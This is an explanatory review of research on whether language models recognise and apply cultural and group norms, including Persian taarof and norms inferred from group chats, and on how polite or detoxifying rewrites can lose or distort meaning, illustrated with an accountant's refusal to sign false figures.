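| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | 71.5% | 92.8% |
| People | Not tested | 91.6% | 95.6% |

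The human figures come from small groups. Two graduate students judged 480 stories with the rule. For the middle column, students from India, China and South Korea each judged 12 stories about their own country, so the 91.6% figure is based on 36 stories. The models, by contrast, had to know the etiquette of 75 countries, which no person does.

Singh and colleagues show that a flaw in the test explains much of the newer models' apparent lack of progress when they are given only the country. For 797 of the 2,615 stories, the correct answer is "neither", which is supposed to mean that the rule paired with the story doesn't apply to it. The country-only version leaves out that rule, so the model can't determine whether it applies.

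When Gemini 3.8 Flash saw only the country, it got all 797 stories in which no norm applied wrong. Those errors limited its highest possible score to 69.5%, so its score of 65.3% means it was right on about 94% of the stories in which a norm did apply.

Singh and colleagues also asked the two questions separately. They report a statistic called Youden's *J*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The average accuracy across the two possible answers is (*J* + 1) / 2, which gives these figures:

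| Question | Model | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply? | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 69% | 90% |
| Does the rule apply? | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58% | 76% | 90% |
| Does the action follow the norm? | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 86% | 98% |
| Does the action follow the norm? | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 97% | 98% |

Both models apply an explicit rule almost perfectly, at least in simple stories where it clearly applies. Gemini does almost as well without the rule. GPT-5.6 Luna drops from 98% to 78% without it, so it probably fails to recall or recognise many norms that it could apply if someone stated them.

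The five small open models in the same study, even when given the rule, classified it as irrelevant 38 percentage points more often, on average, when the action broke it than when the action followed it. The rule was equally relevant in both cases. Many revising systems first select the relevant rules and then check the draft for breaches. If one of these small models did the selecting, the system would tend to discard the rules that the draft broke. The two larger models showed no such bias when given the rule.

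### Knowing a norm and using it

*CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models apply the norms they have learned. Its 5,378 questions cover 53 countries and regions. Each question is built on three norms and presented in three formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the best of four options 91.6% of the time. When it had to judge separately whether each option was appropriate, it got all four right only 52.2% of the time. The paper concludes that models have a lot of cultural knowledge but often don't use it effectively.

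That drop exaggerates the problem, because one mistake makes the whole question count as wrong. A model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time would get all four right only about 52% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. In the third format, the model writes its own reply and a trained verifier scores it from −100 to 100, so Gemini's 56.4 isn't comparable with the percentages. Still, a visitor asking about dinner in Cairo doesn't supply four options with the right answer among them, so the multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how good the model's advice would be.

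Models also estimate norms better for some regions than for others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates and the real norms within each society ranged from 0.91 in one region to 0.79 in another. Three other leading models showed a similar spread. A model that underestimates how much norms vary will tend to miss local exceptions, such as the food left on the plate. Writing the norm out before answering, as NORMCRAFT does, helps only if the model can state the exception.

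### When "no" means "ask me again"

Some norms are hard to recognise because people follow them by saying the opposite of what they mean. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness.

In one scenario, a boss in an Iranian office gets up to pour coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first, even if they want some, perhaps with "No, thank you, please don't trouble yourself." The boss can then offer again, and the employee can accept. If the boss took the first answer literally, the employee would go without coffee. An employee who said "Yes, please" straight away would be polite by the standards of many other countries but would have skipped the initial refusal.

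A taxi driver says, "Be my guest this time," but expects the passenger to insist on paying. A passenger who replies, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" and gets out has been polite but hasn't paid the fare the driver expected.

The benchmark contains 450 role-plays on 12 topics. Taarof is expected in 70% of them and out of place in the rest. In one role-play where it is out of place, an employee brings a special tea from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, who might seem disrespectful if they declined. In both scenarios, someone is offered a hot drink at work, so a rule like "Decline the first offer" would be right in one and wrong in the other.

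| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Their higher scores in the right-hand column don't show that they recognised when taarof was out of place, because a model with no knowledge of taarof would also score well there. Each human group had only 11 people. Native speakers didn't give the expected answer almost one time in five when taarof was called for, so some expected answers may be open to dispute.

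#### The effect of language and training

The models had learned more about taarof than their scores in English suggest. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33.1 points. The English prompts had already stated that the scene was in Iran, but removing that statement made little difference to the larger models. These models relied on the language of the prompt, rather than the stated country, to recognize that the norm applied. This failure of recognition would affect an Iranian employee who asked for advice in English.

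Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on scenarios held out of the training data.

| Method | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Training on example answers | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Putting 12 examples in the prompt, without training, raised the first figure to 57.6%. That is almost as good as training on example answers, and much cheaper. Training on pairs brought the model close to native speakers when taarof was expected. Accuracy also rose slightly when taarof was out of place, so the model had not just learned to refuse everything. But that rise was only two scenarios, and the result is still well below native speakers' 90.9%. The models in this study are old, and current ones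 may need less help.

A model can also follow a norm for the wrong reason. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires at first. But it explained that sharing food was inappropriate, "especially given our genders". According to Gohari Sadr and colleagues, the norm in this scenario has nothing to do with gender. A grader that checked only whether the model declined would miss the mistake, and the explanation might well offend the colleague.

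### Polite replies that break the norm

A politeness score won't detect most of these failures. The politeness metric mentioned earlier rated at least 43% of Llama 3's replies in the taarof test polite even though they were wrong. A system that revised only impolite drafts would send all those replies unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues, who developed CRISP, found a similar problem in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. In one of their cases, an employee at a German workplace receives a farewell gift from coworkers, and the dataset's norm is to open it in front of them. General-purpose reward models gave a higher score to a reply that recommended thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private. Many German coworkers might not mind this, but it goes against the stated norm.

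The researchers also had reward models pick the best of 16 replies to questions from *CultureForest*. Picking at random gave an average score of 56.9. All seven general-purpose reward models scored slightly lower, between 54.4 and 56.2, while CRISP's larger reward model reached 60.2.

The effect was much larger when the researchers trained a small model using these scores. Training with a general-purpose reward model lowered its score on the *CultureForest* questions from 56.2 to 24.0, while training with CRISP's reward model raised it to 57.6. Training with the general-purpose reward model doesn't always do harm, though, since it improved the same small model's rating on the researchers' own test from 3.27 to 3.52 out of 5.

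CRISP's results also suggest that recognising a norm and applying it need separate attention. Training against its reward model greatly improved answers to questions where the original model had failed to identify the norm, but worsened answers where the original model had already identified it clearly. A developer who looked only at the average improvement might not notice that the model had become worse at using norms it already recognised. An additional reward for reasoning based on the right norm reduced this decline.

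### Norms that a group only demonstrates

Small groups often have unwritten norms that a newcomer can infer from how the members behave. In *LoSoNA*, a model reads a group chat where members demonstrate a norm two or three times. They might answer yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", or respond to bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy. The model then writes the next message as a member of the group.

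The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one hinting that the chat might contain "a repeated local pattern or norm". The hint did not identify the norm.

| Model | Followed the norm, no hint | Followed the norm, with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

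Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 could evidently infer and follow most of the norms, but usually didn't look for them without the hint. The hint fixed 18 of Gemini's 24 failures and caused no new ones. It barely changed GPT-5.5's results, so that model's failures probably had another cause.

The benchmark has only 38 scenarios, so the smaller differences could be chance. Scores without a hint are low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios in which an earlier Gemini model's usual style of reply broke the norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies, including its own, but the overall pattern held when Claude Opus 4.8 rescored them. An operator can add one extra sentence to the prompt with almost no effort, but Mistral's result is a reason to test it on the model in question first.

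In *SCENE*, other group members object after a model breaches a norm. The share of objections that led the model to apologise or change its behaviour ranged from 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Models responded this way to 80.4% of direct objections but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. This is a serious weakness for a system that learns from a group's reactions, because people often tease an offender to avoid a confrontation.

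Models' default behavior can also override a norm. When a group used first names and other informal address, the models followed that norm 99.3% of the time, but they followed a norm of formal address only 64.3% of the time. An assistant that defaults to informal address might drop the title from a message to Director Wang even if everyone else in the department's chat used it.

### Learning an arbitrary rule from silence

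*LoSoNA* and *SCENE* use norms that could have appeared in a model's training data. Wynn and colleagues ruled this out in their *Reading the Room* experiments by using 48 arbitrary rules, such as adding a tick symbol, using the word "true" exactly twice and writing "drendal" for "and".

A newcomer, played by a small Gemma 3 model, discusses difficult multiple-choice questions with two agents that already follow one of the rules. If the newcomer's message also follows the rule, the other agents share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer find the answer. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first but takes part more and more over 50 questions.

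Even with a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. A version that used the much stronger Claude Sonnet did little better. The researchers therefore gave the newcomer a normative module, the editing component described earlier, and compared four designs.

| Module | How it works | How well it followed the rules |
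|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Edits the message to match transcripts of the other agents, without stating a rule | Best overall, at about 61% |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down the rule it sees in the transcripts, then edits | 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B |
| Contrastive | Compares accepted messages with the newcomer's rejected ones, writes down the rule, then edits | Very well on some rules, never on many others |
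| Theory of Mind | Records what each agent seems to believe and enforce, revises its guess after each discussion, then edits | Especially well on rules about symbols |

Infer + Edit depends heavily on which model runs it. Direct Edit is more consistent, but it leaves no written rule for an operator to inspect.

Modules followed rules about adding a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time on average, but rules about an exact number of words only 17% of the time. To follow "exactly twice", a module has to infer the number from the examples and then check the whole message, so the low score could reflect poor inference, poor application or both. When a rule required messages to begin with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B complied 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 1.6% of the time for "zorbax". This difference is harder to explain because the two rules are equally simple.

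#### Copying habits along with the norm

The modules also copied habits that nobody enforced. The better a module followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied. Similarly, someone who joins an office team that always states its deadlines might pick up both that practice and one member's fondness for exclamation marks.

Direct Edit copied habits partly because its prompt asks the model to make the message consistent with "the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", which include an agent's habits. The Contrastive module's prompt defines a norm as behaviour whose absence leads to exclusion, yet it still copied habits, though somewhat fewer than Direct Edit. The information it needed to tell habits from norms was available, since the other agents did not withhold their reasoning from a newcomer who lacked the habits.

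In a final test, copying had a downside. The newcomer had a limit of 200 words, and the new habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, used up many of them. Although the modules had information about the limit, accuracy on the questions and the rate of following the rule both fell by more than half for those using Gemma 4 31B, previously the strongest model. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on preschool children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying has a downside.

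#### From invented rules to real communities

Invented rules are good for testing whether a system can learn a norm on the spot, and a program can check most of them exactly, without a judge's opinion.

The failure rates are much weaker evidence about real communities. Real norms often have a purpose and resemble norms elsewhere, so a model's general knowledge would help. People also explain, hint and forgive, whereas these agents enforced one rule every time with the same two words. Real groups are harder in other ways, because they have many norms at once, some of which conflict or apply only to certain members. The newcomer was also a small model, and a stronger one might do better with the same module.

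The tendency to confuse habits with norms is more likely to carry over to real groups. They have many habits that nobody enforces, and a newcomer sees these far more often than it sees someone punished for breaking a norm. A human newcomer who can't tell the difference can ask a colleague, but none of the four modules could.

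## How does rewriting lose meaning?

Suppose an accountant is asked to sign a report and replies, "I won't sign this; the figures are false." The message contains a refusal and an accusation, and expresses no doubt about either. An assistant that classed it as too blunt for a manager might propose any of these versions:

| Version | Refusal | Accusation | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't sign this, because the figures are wrong." | Kept, though "can't" suggests an obstacle and "won't" a decision | Weaker, because "false" could mean faked and "wrong" suggests a mistake | Kept |
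| "I'm not comfortable signing this yet, as some of the figures may be wrong." | Now a delay | Now a possible mistake in some figures | Lost |
| "Thank you for sending this. Could we go over the figures before I sign?" | Gone, since the accountant now expects to sign | Gone | Gone, along with the claim |

The third version is the most polite and the most dangerous, because if the figures later turn out to be fraudulent, the record will show that the accountant was willing to sign.

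Politeness doesn't require any of these losses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) lists ways people soften a refusal, including apologies, hedges, explanations and offers of an alternative. A hedge changes the claim, but an apology leaves the refusal intact, as in "I'm sorry, but I won't sign this. The figures are false." The same study found that models refused users' requests explicitly about 90% of the time and never hedged, so they can write plain refusals.

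### Rewriting can also add certainty

Politeness tends to make a message less certain, but rewriting for other purposes more often adds certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiologist had written that a lung disease was one possible explanation for an abnormality. The paraphrase attributed the abnormality to the disease, which could lead a doctor to treat the disease too soon.

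A judge model compared the certainty of each original with that of its rewrite. Depending on the rewriting model, certainty changed in 37.5% to 64.0% of paraphrased scientific findings and in 44.3% to 75.3% of findings rewritten as news. The rates for radiology were lower, between 12.5% and 38.3%. Most rewriting models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

The accountant's message is already certain, so the more relevant figure is how often models weaken confident sentences. Four of the five models each weakened between 20% and 50% of the most confident scientific findings. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, as Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

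### Measuring what a rewrite preserves

Researchers often measure preservation with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The simplest vectors just count words, and they show how the score can mislead. The table compares two rewrites with the original, "I will not sign this; the figures are false."

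| Rewrite | Words in common | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "I will sign this; the figures are false." | 8 | 0.94 |
| "I refuse to approve the report because its numbers are untrue." | 3 | 0.30 |

The first rewrite reverses the refusal by dropping one word, yet it scores three times as high as the second, which keeps the refusal. Modern embeddings recognise synonyms, so they would rate the second rewrite much higher. But they can still miss the dropped "not" because the similarity they measure mostly reflects the topic, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out. A weakened refusal such as "I'm not comfortable signing this yet" can score well for the same reason, since it is still about signing the report.

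A model's edit can reverse a writer's claim while staying on the same topic. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude Haiku model, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

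Training an embedding model on negation could help, but it may make lost certainty harder to detect. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training on 50,000 sentences, each paired with a hedged and a negated version. The training moves "I will probably go to school" closer to "I will go to school" and "I will not go to school" further away. A check using such a model should catch the accountant's missing "not", but it might miss an added "may".

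Entailment is a stricter test. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The accountant's message entails "I won't sign this", but "I won't sign this" doesn't entail the message, because it leaves out the accusation. Testing in both directions therefore catches omissions as well as additions.

The two-way test is too strict for polite rewriting. The original doesn't entail "I'm sorry", so a rewrite that adds even a harmless apology would fail. A more practical check would ignore courtesies and require the rewrite to entail each of the speaker's main points. In this example, those points are that the accountant refuses to sign and that the figures are false. The third version in the first table entails neither, so it would fail.

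People can weigh all of this at once, but they often disagree. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The judge therefore matches the group better than a typical person does, but it could easily be wrong about any single rewrite.

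### The trade-off in detoxification

Text detoxification, which removes insults and swearing from a text, is a well-studied kind of polite rewriting. A good rewrite has to remove the offence, keep the content and read fluently. ParaDetox, an English dataset, set the pattern for collecting human examples in three steps:

1. An annotator rewrites a toxic text politely, or skips it if that is impossible.
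2. Annotators check whether the two texts mean the same.
3. Annotators check whether the rewrite is still offensive.

Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, adapted this method for a competition in 15 languages. They ranked systems by a joint score, averaged over *n* texts:

*J* = (1/*n*) Σ TOX × SIM × FL

All three factors lie between 0 and 1:

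- **TOX** measures the removal of offence. A classifier estimates how toxic the output is. An output more toxic than the original gets 0, and one less toxic than a human rewrite gets 1.
- **SIM** measures content with embeddings. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) gives the weights as 0.4 for similarity to the original and 0.6 for similarity to the human rewrite.
- **FL** measures fluency, using a model designed to evaluate translations.

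Because the factors are multiplied, a system can't win on one of them alone. Copying the original keeps all the content but leaves the offence in, while "Have a nice day" is fluent and inoffensive but has lost the content. A smaller loss of content can still pay off, as these invented scores for the accountant's message show:

| Rewrite | TOX | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't sign this, because the figures are false." | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
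| "I'd like to sign this once we've checked the figures." | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The second rewrite abandons the refusal and still wins, because it sounds friendlier and stays on the topic.

One system that prompted GPT-4o-mini, without further training, averaged 0.768 on the nine languages that had training data and 0.718 on the six new ones. A system that scored about 0.92 on each factor would get a product of 0.768. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes automatic methods in the 2025 competition as still far from the human baseline, with the lowest scores in Tatar. GPT-4o-mini is now old, and current models may do considerably better.

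Scores from before 2025 are less trustworthy. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared automatic measures with human ratings of 16,600 rewrites in nine languages. The previous joint score matched the human ratings worst in every language. Its fluency factor, which counted characters shared with a human rewrite, barely correlated with human ratings of fluency in five languages.

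### When the offence is the content

Detoxification is easiest when the offensive word only adds emphasis. In one of the competition's examples, a German complaint about a "shitty year" becomes one about a "bad year", and little is lost. Insults are harder. A Ukrainian speaker calls someone a beast and asks what the person is needed for, and the rewrite keeps only the question. An Amharic rewrite is better because it changes "you filth" to "you are not a good person", which keeps the low opinion in milder words.

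Some sentences would have nothing left if their toxic content were removed. The annotator for Japanese considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote only 600, mostly because the rest were toxic throughout. For French, sentences that a model classified as impossible to detoxify were filtered out first, which removed about half of the highly toxic sentences but only 22% of the less toxic ones. Excluding such sentences is a sensible way to build a dataset, but it means that the competition scores measure performance on the easier cases.

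Even careful human rewrites lose some force. A judge model rated only 10.8% of the French rewrites as having the same content with no change. It rated 61.6% as slightly changed in tone, 24.3% as less emotionally intense and 3.3% as missing some content. Dementieva and colleagues regard this as strong preservation, which is fair for abusive comments. In a complaint, however, the intensity is part of the message, because a company may reasonably deal with a furious customer before a mildly disappointed one.

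The accountant's message offends because of what it claims, not because of a rude word that a system could delete, so removing the offence also removes the claim. Similarly, RENOVI's remedies that turn a refused invitation into an acceptance remove the refusal along with the offence.

### Whose writing changes most

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, then measured how similar the Indian and American texts were and how often a simple classifier could identify the writer's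 country.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The emails are the most relevant to rewriting because they contain few explicit references to food or festivals. Given the drop in accuracy, the suggestions seem to have also changed how people addressed a superior. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

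To test whether both groups were moving towards the model's own style, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions in each country with people who wrote alone in the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian writing. Both effects are small, but the Indian participants moved further and took more of their text from the model, 53% on average compared with 42% for the Americans.

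The content changed too. Without suggestions, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. A text written with suggestions still mentioned lamps and fireworks, but described a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday. GPT-4o is now an old model. The participants were also writing new texts, not having finished ones rewritten. A system that rewrites the whole message could change more, because the writer doesn't choose each phrase.

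*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports that toxicity detectors associated features of African American English with higher toxicity, which led to more suppression of Black authors' speech. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that models adjusted to produce less toxic text became worse at predicting text in general, but much more so for African American English and text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". This language often appeared in training examples labelled toxic, so the methods steered models away from the language itself.

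The particular models in these results are outdated, but a rewriting system could still have the same fault if its detector learned from similar labels. Such a system would flag, and therefore rewrite, harmless messages in the dialect more often. The joint score might not reveal the damage, because its toxicity factor also comes from a classifier.

### Rewriting a rewrite

The sender's assistant may soften a message, another system may translate it, and the recipient's assistant may then summarise it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times to study how errors build up.

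In one news report, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced by 100 rounds of translation into Thai and back, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. Translation through French lost facts much more slowly. In the most complex translation chains, with four other languages and two models, only about 5% of the facts survived ten rounds. Repeated rephrasing within English also lost facts.

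The documents stayed closer to the originals when the prompt forbade adding, omitting or changing details. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also helped. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. These tests used only 30 documents and an old model with 8 billion parameters.

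Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness, by always choosing the most likely next word, increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims more confident. The two results are compatible because, with little randomness, a model may settle on one wording and stop losing facts, but that wording can be more confident than the source.

The drift in certainty also varied with the kind of text. In scientific findings, most of the change came with the first rewrite, but in radiology text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that notes gradually lost fine detail over five rounds, a loss that someone checking only the gist would miss. The rephrased notes remained just as useful for predicting whether a patient would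 return to hospital, but became less useful for assigning diagnostic codes.

### Which remedies work

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to preserve the meaning. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. With the instruction about certainty, rewrites raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, but about 40% were still distorted.

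*Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, found that telling a model to preserve the author's voice made its changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same. The instructions worked better at stopping a model from adding things than at stopping it from removing contractions and first-person words, such as those in the accountant's "I won't."

Models have also made large changes when asked for minimal edits. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, models told to make only necessary corrections still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed these proportions by less than 5%. A program could enforce a limit by locking every word outside a marked phrase, but limiting the number of changes wouldn't be enough, since a single change, such as deleting "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

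A fidelity check compares each rewrite with the original and rejects those that change the meaning. MetaMind's selection score has no term for preserving meaning. Belem and colleagues propose such a check for certainty but didn't test it. One team in the detoxification competition did something similar by generating several rewrites and choosing among them by similarity to the original and toxicity. However, a rewrite missing a "not" could still score well on similarity. In the accountant example, the check should confirm that the rewrite keeps the refusal to sign and the statement that the figures are false, without adding doubt. If no rewrite passes, the system should keep the original.

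Another solution is to show the speaker both the original and the rewrite. Protasov and colleagues argue that detoxification tools should make suggestions and leave the final choice to the user. People wearing Hua and colleagues' headset had that choice and rejected about half of the rewrites, but the study didn't test whether they noticed every change of meaning.

People may be satisfied with a rewrite even when it changes what they meant. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a model. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among those who had no access. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. If a rewrite removes an accountant's refusal to sign, the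 system could add a note: "This version leaves out your refusal to sign."

The last option is to leave the text alone and offer advice. In the same experiment, people who wrote most of the essay themselves and used the model mainly for information or criticism produced essays much like those of people without access to it. They chose to use it that way, so they may already have held firmer opinions. Still, of these remedies, only this one has evidence that writers kept their own position. An assistant could tell the accountant, "Your manager may read this as an accusation of fraud. Is that what you mean?" If it is, the message needs no rewriting.
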